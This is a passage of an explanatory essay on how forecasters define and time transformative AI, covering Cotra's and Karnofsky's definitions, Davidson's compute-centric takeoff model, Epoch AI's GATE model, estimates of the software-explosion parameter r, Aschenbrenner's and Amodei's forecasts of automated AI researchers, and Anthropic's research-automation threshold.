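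PASTA could cause the growth that Cotra's definition measures. New technology depends on ideas, and Karnofsky argues that the number of ideas depends on how many minds are looking for them. In 2021 computers already helped with innovation, but it was still limited by the number of people, which grows slowly. PASTA systems could find cheaper ways to run more PASTA systems, which would have more ideas, including ideas for running still more. They wouldn't need to be more intelligent than people or redesign their own minds. Karnofsky's argument resembles Solomonoff's about a growing population of artificial scientists, but doesn't use his equations.

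Karnofsky based his dates on Cotra's anchors. *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of her report, gives more than a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2055 and about 80 per cent by 2100. The same anchors therefore produced almost the same result for a definition based on economic growth and one based on automated science, which supports Epoch AI's suspicion.

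In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. Her first listed reason was a lower bar for "transformative". She had previously imagined, much as Karnofsky did, that AI would have to automate science in general. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the tasks in AI research and engineering, because the resulting systems could automate the rest of science soon afterwards. For example, if human researchers would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times as fast would reduce that to one year.

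One field should be easier to automate than all of them, and Cotra thought AI research especially suitable because a model could learn much of it from short trials. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objected that she was treating human labour as the main bottleneck, when computing power limits even many small experiments. This objection is a serious problem for the factor of ten, because with Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55, researchers on a fixed stock of chips would have to work about 66 times as fast to make software progress ten times as fast. The lower bar may still be right, but automating "most" tasks may fall well short of it.

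### Research changes before the economy does

A company's AI could do all of its AI research, ten times as fast as its staff used to, while the world economy still grew by 3 per cent a year. That AI would be transformative by Cotra's 2022 bar. It wouldn't be PASTA, which has to cover science and technology in general. It probably wouldn't meet her growth definition either, even assuming that people used it wherever that was profitable. An AI that can only do AI research wouldn't make farms or hospitals more productive, although its successors might.

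Under Karnofsky's rough definition, it is too early to say whether this AI is transformative. If the company's later systems transform the economy, the AI that designed them arguably brought about the transition and was transformative all along, but if progress stalls the following year, it never was. Of two identical systems, one could therefore count as transformative and the other not, because of what happened after they had done their work.

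### The economy changes but research does not

An AI that could do most clerical, retail and driving jobs but no research would meet the jobs condition, and if companies used it widely, the change might well rank with the Industrial Revolution. It would still be hard for the economy to reach Cotra's growth rate. If the AI doubled world output over ten years, on top of ordinary growth of 3 per cent a year, the economy would grow by about 10 per cent a year. Growth might fall back once the AI had taken over the jobs it could do.

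Economists' forecasts are lower still. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) describes a scenario by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI raises productivity by 18 per cent over a decade and also adds a percentage point to annual growth. Output nearly doubles in 20 years. At Cotra's rate, it would double eight times in the same period, to 256 times its original size.

For automated AI research, this case is the bigger problem. In it, the milestone has arrived by at least one of Karnofsky's conditions, but people still do all the research and his feedback loop hasn't started. Higher profits might pay for more chips and researchers, but companies could already pay for those before the milestone. Karnofsky doubted that such a case would last, because he expected an AI able to do most jobs to far surpass people in some areas. Cotra did expect a milder version, in which AI is very useful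 but not transformative. In 2020 she thought that models trained on short trials could automate more than 5 per cent of economically valuable work, such as customer service and scheduling, or make it much more efficient.

### The delay between ability and effect

Neither Karnofsky's rough definition nor Cotra's growth rate specifies how long an AI's abilities take to change the economy. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* includes a forecast which assumes that productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted it. If AI followed that pattern, a model capable enough in 2030 would affect growth figures around 2050. In her 2022 update, Cotra was somewhat surprised that companies hadn't made more commercial use of language models, and took this as some evidence that it is harder to get economic impact from a capable model than she had believed.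 Another commenter on her post pointed out that regulation could add to the delay.

Cotra assumes that AI is used everywhere it would be profitable, so delays in adoption don't affect when the milestone is reached. But this means nobody can observe the milestone directly, because economic statistics reflect only actual use. Somebody would have to estimate how fast the economy would grow if every business that could profit from the AI had adopted it.

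Without that assumption, people have to wait to confirm the growth and science conditions. Showing that output has doubled in two and a half years takes at least that many years of data, and the science condition depends on who eventually gets the credit. Karnofsky hoped his detailed definition would help people judge whether transformative AI had arrived, and the jobs condition does help, since people can test an AI's abilities and costs. The delay matters little to a grant-maker, which mainly wants to know whether a transition is plausible within the next 10 to 20 years. But a company deciding whether its AI should run the next round of research can't wait for the growth figures, because if its research were going ten times as fast, two and a half years would bring 25 years of progress at the old pace.

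## Full automation in compute-based takeoff models

Full automation is the point at which AI could perform every task in a given category, whether or not people have deployed it to do so. Unlike a growth rate, it describes what AI can do, so forecasters can try to relate it to the computing power used in training. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used full automation as the end point of a takeoff and built an economic model to estimate how long the takeoff would last.

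### The 20 per cent and 100 per cent milestones

In Davidson's model, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that happens in the brain. A plumber's cognitive tasks include diagnosing a leak and deciding how to fix it, but not tightening the joint.

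Each task counts in proportion to what people earned while doing it in 2020. If workers earned $50 trillion that year, including $500 billion for answering customers' questions, that task makes up 1 per cent of the total. AI research counts for very little on this measure, because so few people did it.

"Readily" means that organisations would profit from changing their software and working practices to use the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough chips, and in the full *Takeoff speeds report* Davidson distinguishes it from "perform". An AI that writes emails as well as people do can perform the task, but AI could automate it only if there were enough computing power to replace everyone who writes emails.

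Davidson admits that the choice of 20 per cent is somewhat arbitrary. Five per cent might reflect a single success such as self-driving vehicles, and at 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the economy. At 20 per cent it could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. In 2023 he put the share at under 1 per cent.

### The gap between the milestones

Davidson assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train a fully capable AI with the algorithms of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. His median estimate is 10³⁶ operations, adjusted slightly upward from Cotra's brain anchors. He then asks how much lower the effective compute requirement would be for an AI that could do 20 per cent of the tasks.

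The evidence on the size of this gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would then be about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Among people, a 10 per cent larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. Extrapolating that relationship a very long way gives 120 more points for a brain ten times the size, which suggests a gap of only about two orders of magnitude. Neither comparison is closely related to the share of paid work an AI could take over. Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude and considered anything from one to eight plausible, so in his central case the 20 per cent milestone takes 10³² operations.

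The speed of crossing depends on three quantities:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson expected investment to rise sharply once AI's economic potential became obvious, which he thought would happen when AI could automate about 6 per cent of tasks. After that, software efficiency would double about every 2.2 years. World spending on AI chips would double about every three years, and the computing power a dollar buys would at first double at the same rate. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run could triple each year until it reached a ceiling. Altogether, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so growth of four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

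### How automated tasks speed up the rest

The eight-year figure applies if people use the AI only for demonstrations. In Davidson's full model, AI also takes over tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, so all three quantities grow faster as the takeoff goes on.

Suppose AI automates half of all research tasks. The researchers can concentrate on the other half, with twice as many people on each task, so if AI merely matches what people used to produce on its half, total output doubles. If AI produces far more than that, output rises further, until the tasks left to people hold it back. For a share *x* of tasks, the increase lies between

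1 / (1 − *x*) and 1 / (1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/*ρ*)

where *ρ* is a negative number that describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the second exponent 3.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The smallest increase in this table is the maximum under Amdahl's law. At 50 per cent, Davidson allows up to an eightfold increase because he thinks a very large amount of one kind of research work can partly replace another. If *ρ* is much more negative, the two columns are nearly the same.

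The model includes some tasks that neither people nor AI can do. In hardware research, equipment does these tasks. Davidson made what he called a wild guess that unlimited AI labour without more equipment would speed up hardware progress about a hundredfold. In software research, computing power for experiments plays the same role as equipment.

### A worked example

Suppose full automation takes 10³⁶ operations, the gap is four orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year without AI's help. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 20 per cent of tasks, and that growth speeds up by whichever of the two formulas gives the smaller increase.

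| Effective compute | Average share automated | Speed-up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² to 10³³ | 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 years |
| 10³³ to 10³⁴ | 50% | 2 times | 1.0 years |
| 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 70% | 3.3 times | 0.6 years |
| 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ | 90% | 10 times | 0.2 years |

The crossing takes 3.2 years instead of eight, and half of that time passes before AI can do half of the tasks. With the larger formula, the crossing takes about one year. If half of the original growth comes from spending that AI doesn't speed up, the smaller formula gives 4.2 years. None of these figures account for ideas getting harder to find.

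A narrower gap shortens the takeoff but can delay full automation. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁸ operations, and AI gives no help before the 20 per cent milestone. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI reaches that milestone after eight years and full automation after a little over 11. With a gap of two, it reaches them after 12 and 13.6 years. Davidson found the same trade-off in his simulations. It arises because weaker systems that are already useful help to build the stronger ones.

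### Davidson's estimates

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple division, without AI's help | 8 |
| Full model, without AI's help | 12 |
| Full model, with AI's help | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

When AI doesn't help, the full model gives a slower takeoff than simple division does, because it includes more bottlenecks. The simulations have a shorter median than the central case partly because many of them use a lower training requirement, which rules out a wide gap. Davidson's own median, after allowing for what the model omits, was also three years. He gave a 10 per cent chance that the takeoff would last under four months and the same chance that it would last more than 20 years.

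For tasks in software and hardware research alone, his median was five years. This is longer than his median for all tasks because AI may be able to do 20 per cent of research tasks well before it can do 20 per cent of all tasks, so the research takeoff would start earlier. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do all tasks, because by then AI would have multiplied the labour in software research more than tenfold.

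These growth rates have proved too low. Scott Alexander reported growth of 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, the four orders of magnitude in the worked example would take under four years without AI's help and about a year and a half with it.

### GATE: letting investment respond

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates the growth of investment, which Davidson set by hand. One module turns investment into effective compute, a second turns that compute into automated tasks, and a third turns automated tasks into economic output, part of which pays for more AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each date to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Expanding chip factories and other capital costs more when the planner does it quickly.

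This means full automation depends partly on the expected rewards. If automating the last tasks would be very profitable, the planner spends more to reach them sooner. But the planner in the basic version knows how much compute full automation requires, whereas real investors don't. An optional part of *GATE* gives investors uncertain beliefs, which they revise as results come in, and Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to moderate investment.

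*GATE* also lets users choose whether people whose tasks AI takes over all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good. The first option matches the reasoning behind Davidson's formula, in which automating 50 per cent of tasks doubles output partly because everyone moves to the other half. An AI company might be able to reassign its programmers this way, though a good programmer may be a poor judge of which experiments to run.

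### The software intelligence explosion and the parameter r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson narrowed the milestone from automating the whole economy to automating AI research. They defined ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) as systems that could handle the entire development cycle alone, from forming research questions to testing and refining new AI. They then asked whether software progress could keep accelerating without additional chips, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion.

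Such systems could do the work of millions of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research work. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that an expert AI researcher would need no more compute to run than a current model.

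A large workforce makes research faster at first, but it also uses up the easier ideas sooner. The parameter *r* measures which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers, and the next doubling of effort comes sooner. If *r* is one half, doubling the effort gives only 1.4 times as many researchers, and progress slows down.

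Chan and colleagues derive this from an equation for the level of software, *A*, and the amount of research labour, *E*:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

The exponent *λ* describes how much research speeds up when labour is added, and *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate of software is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). This rate rises over time if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1.

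If *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, the averages from three areas of AI research, each doubling of software takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. According to the equation, software would become infinitely good about two months later, which Chan and colleagues agree is impossible.

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. Halving both *λ* and *β* leaves *r* unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17. The smaller value of *λ* may well be more realistic. A *λ* above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas Trammell's point about duplicated discoveries suggests that the pace would less than double.

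Training time also sets a limit. In the 17-month example, each doubling of software from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the last takes about two weeks. A large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, but they don't know how much that would help.

### Estimates of r

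After its first paper, Forethought published Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), which models the initial speed-up from ASARA and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill gave further estimates of *r* in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The comparison below, from the economist Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes an earlier estimate for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

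| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | Not given | 1–4 |

Most of these central values are above 1, but the data come from years when companies were also buying many more chips. Some of the apparent return to research effort may be a return to computing power, in which case *r* would be lower with chips held fixed. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting paper authors, which could bias the result either way. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including those would raise *r*.

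An explosion may not require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some research tasks, but progress still accelerates without limit if the share they keep shrinks fast enough and the computing power needed to run AI also falls fast enough. More efficient AI doesn't help if the human tasks limit progress. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing power over more work. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, although he warns that this isn't a probability. On this account, the rate at which AI takes over research is more useful for forecasting than the date on which it takes over the last task.

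In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to today's AI companies. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale, and calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with a model 16 points above one from early 2025. That comes to 9 per cent a point even if the fourfold figure is right, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is too high. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over the period, and the latest points probably raised productivity more than the first.

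### Does experiment compute prevent it?

The equation for *r* has no term for the chips used to run experiments. If researchers and experiments are complements, millions of AI researchers would mostly wait for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers this objection using a standard economic formula, where *ρ* here describes how well labour can substitute for experiments. At a *ρ* of −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

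A thirtyfold ceiling is still high, but it is very sensitive to *ρ*. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, the ceiling is 2 to the power −1/*ρ*. This gives 32 when *ρ* is −0.2 but only 4 when *ρ* is −0.5, the value Davidson had used for research tasks in 2023. Epoch AI, which has made the same objection, knew of no good estimate of *ρ* for AI research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well computing power can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies use many more chips per researcher when computing gets cheaper relative to researchers, the two are probably good substitutes. One version of their analysis found that they are substitutes, which would allow a software intelligence explosion, but the other found that they are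 complements, which would prevent one.

The two versions make different assumptions about how large an experiment must be to be useful. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, each 1 per cent of the size of its largest training run, and then doubles the efficiency of its algorithms. If experiments of the old size are still useful, it can now run 200. But the same improvement has doubled the effective compute of the largest run, so if experiments must stay at 1 per cent of that, the laboratory can still run only 100. Better algorithms therefore remove the bottleneck only in the first case.

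The same question affects *r*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a Cobb-Douglas version in which compute has an exponent of about two thirds. Adding labour alone then gives only about a third of the return, which puts *r* below 1. Even with Redwood Research's higher exponent of 0.55 for labour, an *r* of 1.4 would fall to about 0.8. But if better algorithms multiply the number of useful experiments along with the number of AI researchers, both inputs grow together and the full return applies.

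Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a large automated workforce might get better at this, find experiments that need less compute, or look for improvements that need no experiments. However, some of the most valuable discoveries show little benefit at small scale. One is the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which a laboratory that tested only small models might have missed.

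The objection is strong enough that an *r* above 1, measured with labour alone, doesn't show that full automation would cause an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of either.

### One scale, a fixed list and immediate use

These models place AI systems on a single scale. Davidson's model and *GATE* use effective compute, which treats a better algorithm as equivalent to some number of extra chips. But research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms became about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small AI models and 2.5 times for the largest, so a better algorithm may help little without the chips to use it. In an extreme example they give, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set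 by training compute. With the chips fixed, AI systems would stop improving even if AI researchers kept discovering better algorithms forever.

Davidson's model also fixes the tasks in advance, though he acknowledges that new ones appear over time. One example already in AI research is the large amount of AI-written code that people at Anthropic have to review. Suppose AI automates everything except review, which used to take 5 per cent of researchers' time. Under the smaller of Davidson's formulas, research would go 20 times as fast. If the extra code makes review take six times the effort, research would go only 3.3 times as fast.

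The models also assume that AI does all the work it could do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the two, and note that slow adoption or regulation could leave people doing research that AI could do as cheaply. Davidson expected only short delays inside AI companies, because they don't need customers' approval to change how they do research. He lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30 per cent to account for delays and other omissions. Even a short delay could matter late in the takeoff. In his simulations, software took a median of 1.2 years to double when full automation was two years away, and about ten weeks when it was one year away. A company that took the full year allowed by the word "readily" would therefore lose far more progress at the end of the takeoff than at the beginning.

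## The drop-in remote worker and the automated AI researcher in 2024

Davidson's model and *GATE* divide work into tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, instead used whole jobs as milestones in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. One milestone is the drop-in remote worker, an agent that joins a company as a newly hired remote employee would. In the first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, this agent learns how the company works, messages its colleagues, uses the same software they do, and works alone for weeks to finish a large project. The other milestone is the automated AI researcher, which does the entire job of a researcher or engineer at an AI laboratory.

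Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that could fully do his own job or his friends' jobs as AI researchers and engineers. He also writes that AGI will automate nearly every job people can do remotely. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and he mostly writes as though the automated AI researcher and the drop-in remote worker would arrive together.

### From chatbot to colleague

Aschenbrenner based his date on growth in effective compute. Training compute for leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms were adding about as much. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and he compares the improvement in ability to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to rise by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with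 a best guess of about 5, so he predicted a similar jump in ability.

The two trends alone give only 4 in four years. Getting 5 would probably take a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he called plausible, though he thought one costing tens of billions very likely. He also warned that companies were running out of internet text to train on, and that progress could stall if they found no way around this.

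More effective compute alone might only produce a better chatbot. To build an AI that could work as a colleague, developers also had to remove limits that kept models from using abilities they already had, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". An early success was letting a model work through a maths problem step by step instead of answering at once. He thought that to build a remote worker, developers still had to let models absorb a company's documents and code, operate a computer as a person does, and think for much longer.

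He expected the largest gains to come from letting models think for longer. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equalled a few minutes of human thought, and a few million would equal months. He suggested that this might improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. He extrapolated that estimate from a study of the board game Hex, which is very different from office work.

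Aschenbrenner also expected the remote worker's economic effects to arrive suddenly. Companies would have to change their software and routines to use weaker models, and might still be doing so when an agent appeared that needed no such changes. Christiano had argued that slightly worse versions of a powerful AI would already transform the economy, but the time needed to adopt them might prevent that.

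### Why automating one job might be enough

The second essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, argues that an intelligence explosion requires automating only AI research. AI researchers can do all their work on computers, so an AI could do their job without a body. Once it did, it could find the improvements needed to automate other jobs, including better robots.

Aschenbrenner estimated how many automated researchers a company could run in 2027:

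1. He assumed tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour. His total implies about 30 million of them.
2. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo, 3 cents per thousand tokens, $30 million an hour pays for about a trillion tokens.
3. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour matches roughly 170 million people. He rounds this to 200 million.
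4. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million.

The forecast of 24 trillion tokens a day looks reasonable so far, given that Chan, Winter and colleagues estimated 10 trillion a day for OpenAI alone in 2026. But at their rate of tokens per day of research, half of Aschenbrenner's chips would supply only about 24 million researchers.

He also expected that 1 million copies could work at 100 times human speed instead of 100 million at 5 times. The second figure seems to count the speed twice, because the 100 million measures total output, which 20 million copies could produce at 5 times human speed. By the conversion rule he cites, making those 20 million copies about 25 times faster would reduce their number to 160,000. He thought better algorithms would soon allow 100 million copies at 100 times human speed, and he wrote that the exact numbers don't matter much.

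The conclusion does leave a lot of room for error, because it requires only a tenfold speed-up from what Aschenbrenner put at a millionfold increase in research effort. At the existing pace, algorithms would improve by five orders of magnitude in a decade. He argued that automated researchers could do this in a year, ten times as fast as the few hundred people at a leading laboratory. The result would be superintelligence, perhaps within a year of the first automated researchers.

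### Bottlenecks and his answers

Aschenbrenner considered experiment compute the most important bottleneck. He answered that automated researchers would use the same chips at least ten times as well as people do:

- With the computers he expected by 2027, a laboratory could train 100,000 models at GPT-4's level in a year, so even its small experiments would be large by the standards of 2024.
- Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects.
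- An intern told him about a senior researcher who kept rejecting proposed experiments because the results were predictable. AI systems could develop the same intuition by training on the results of millions of experiments.

These are guesses by well-informed people, and Forethought's formula can put the ceiling on either side of his factor of ten.

Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury raised a harder objection. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies produce most of the important algorithmic progress. Bradbury attributed this to academics' lack of compute. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had worked on the wrong problems and didn't know what the companies knew. He added that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI without being far ahead. The first reply is plausible, but academics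 lacked both the knowledge and the compute, so we can't tell from their record which mattered more.

The last parts of the job might also resist automation. Aschenbrenner thought this would delay the explosion by only a couple of years, and gave a slower timetable:

| Years | What AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Most of an engineer's work, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times |
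| 2027–28 | More than 90 per cent of a researcher's work | At least 3 times |
| 2028–29 | All of it | At least 10 times |

Ideas also get harder to find. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms had become 100 times as efficient in four years while the research staff of a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. That implies an *r* of 2, well above the threshold for accelerating progress. But the calculation attributes the whole efficiency gain to researchers, even though computing power also grew about a hundredfold in those years by his own trend.

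Large training runs take months, however good the researchers are. He suggested doing only a handful during the year of the explosion, each incorporating many discoveries. He found this somewhat frightening, because each new model might be far more capable than the one before, with no models in between.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar workforce in October 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, has all the tools of a person working remotely, and can work alone for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

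Amodei's "country of geniuses" consists of drop-in remote workers held to a much higher standard of ability. An agent that could replace an ordinary bookkeeper would be a drop-in remote worker, but it wouldn't qualify for Amodei's country. Aschenbrenner explains how automated research could lead to superintelligence, whereas Amodei assumes that the geniuses already exist and asks what they could do for medicine, poverty and government in the following 5 to 10 years.

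Amodei rejects the idea that such AI systems would transform the world within days, because cells grow at a fixed speed, some questions can't be settled without new data, and laws and habits change slowly. He proposes asking how much extra intelligence helps with each problem, as an economist might ask how much extra labour helps. He guesses that having more talented researchers could raise the rate of the discoveries that drive most progress in biology by a factor of ten or more. Aschenbrenner uses the same tenfold figure for AI research, where experiments need no animals or clinical trials.

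In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* restated the idea as 50 million people appearing around 2027, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. By then, Amodei was also writing about the feedback loop, and he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously.

### One milestone without the other

An agent could handle payroll, customer support, contracts and routine programming but have poor research taste. Most companies could use it as a remote worker, and it might replace much of the world's office staff. At an AI laboratory it would take over the coding and administration, but people would still have to decide what to try next, so by Amdahl's law it might only double the pace of research. The laboratory could spend its profits on more chips, but the agent would not be AGI by Aschenbrenner's test, and his feedback loop would not have started.

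An agent could do excellent AI research but be unable to run a client account, because it forgets the client's past complaints and can't tell when a polite email means the client is about to leave. An advertising agency would have no use for it, but it would still be an automated AI researcher, and by Aschenbrenner's argument it could start an intelligence explosion. He allowed for this case and expected automated research to fix such gaps quickly.

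It is less clear which agent is likelier to come first. Both have to learn an organisation's habits and work for weeks without help, so progress on one should help with the other. AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own research, and Aschenbrenner noted that they know the job well. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the fictional company OpenBrain concentrates on AI research for this reason.

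On the other side, Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, points out that experts often don't write down what they know, and may be unable to. Research taste seems to be this kind of knowledge. Training on past experiments could teach an AI to predict results, but a good researcher also has to recognise which results would be worth having.

### Jobs change when machines do part of them

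Job titles are convenient names for milestones, and OpenAI later set itself goals for an automated research intern and then an automated researcher. But using them suggests that a job will stay the same until a machine can do all of it. Aschenbrenner himself gives the counterexample that if machines take over 80 per cent of the work people did in 1800, everybody ends up doing the remaining 20 per cent.

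Suppose a researcher in 2024 spends four days a week coding and one day choosing experiments. By 2027 AI does the coding, and she spends all five days choosing experiments and checking the AI's work. The AI can do 80 per cent of her 2024 job but very little of her 2027 job, so a laboratory that said its AI did "80 per cent of a researcher's job" would have to specify which year's job it meant.

The word "drop-in" has the same problem. In *AI 2027*, an early agent resembles a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management, and people use it to automate the routine parts of their jobs. A company that has reorganised around such agents may have no vacancy like the ones it advertised in 2024. Its employees manage AIs, so a new agent would have to manage AIs too, or make that arrangement unnecessary. If weaker models already do much of the routine work, the remote worker also has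 less left to transform suddenly.

### Criticism and the record to 2026

Kannegieter argued in August 2024 that language models could not reason, and that a research agent which sometimes invented facts would soon be useless. Neither claim has held up well. Models have since helped solve open mathematical problems, and companies trust them with most of their code. His objection to comparing models with schoolchildren has held up better. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can, but it also invented legal cases. A single scale from preschooler to expert hides this unevenness, which allows a system to reach one of Aschenbrenner's milestones without the other.

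Kannegieter also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his forecasts. According to Fortune (2026), the fund grew to more than $1.5 billion. Aschenbrenner therefore benefits if other investors agree with him, though he loses money if he is wrong. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects to his treatment of AI as a national security matter, arguing that this treatment makes the dangerous rivalry he describes more likely.

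Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done well. The two trends he projected in effective compute add up to tenfold growth a year, and the assessment Scott Alexander reported found 10.7-fold growth. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, within months of the essay. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) also credits him with predicting that electricity would limit new data centres and that models would soon master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The best GPQA score rose from about 60 per cent when he wrote the essay to 94.3 per cent by May 2026.

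Aschenbrenner's financial forecasts have a more mixed record. He expected annual AI investment to rise from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, which implies a little under $300 billion for 2025. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) reports $337 billion in AI infrastructure revenue that year, a roughly comparable figure. He also forecast AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leo do* (2026), an assessment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude, put the best figure at $60 billion in March.

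Aschenbrenner was least accurate about politics. He expected the US government to absorb the leading laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028, but Dubach found little sign of this by May 2026. Aschenbrenner also expected export controls on chips to tighten, but they had loosened.

His date for the automated researcher has not yet passed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI did 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products. That resembles the engineer with blind spots in the first row of his slower timetable, but we can't tell from the share of programming whether research was going 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

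## How AI companies turned research automation into thresholds and goals

Aschenbrenner and Amodei made predictions about automated AI research. AI companies have also used it to set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions, and goals, which are levels they promise to work towards. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published thresholds. Anthropic's have come to depend less on which jobs an AI can do and more on how fast AI improves. OpenAI has also set itself two goals with target dates.

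### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the October version of the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, was the first to include a threshold for AI research. A model would reach it if it could either "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", which the company would judge by testing the model on representative tasks, or "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

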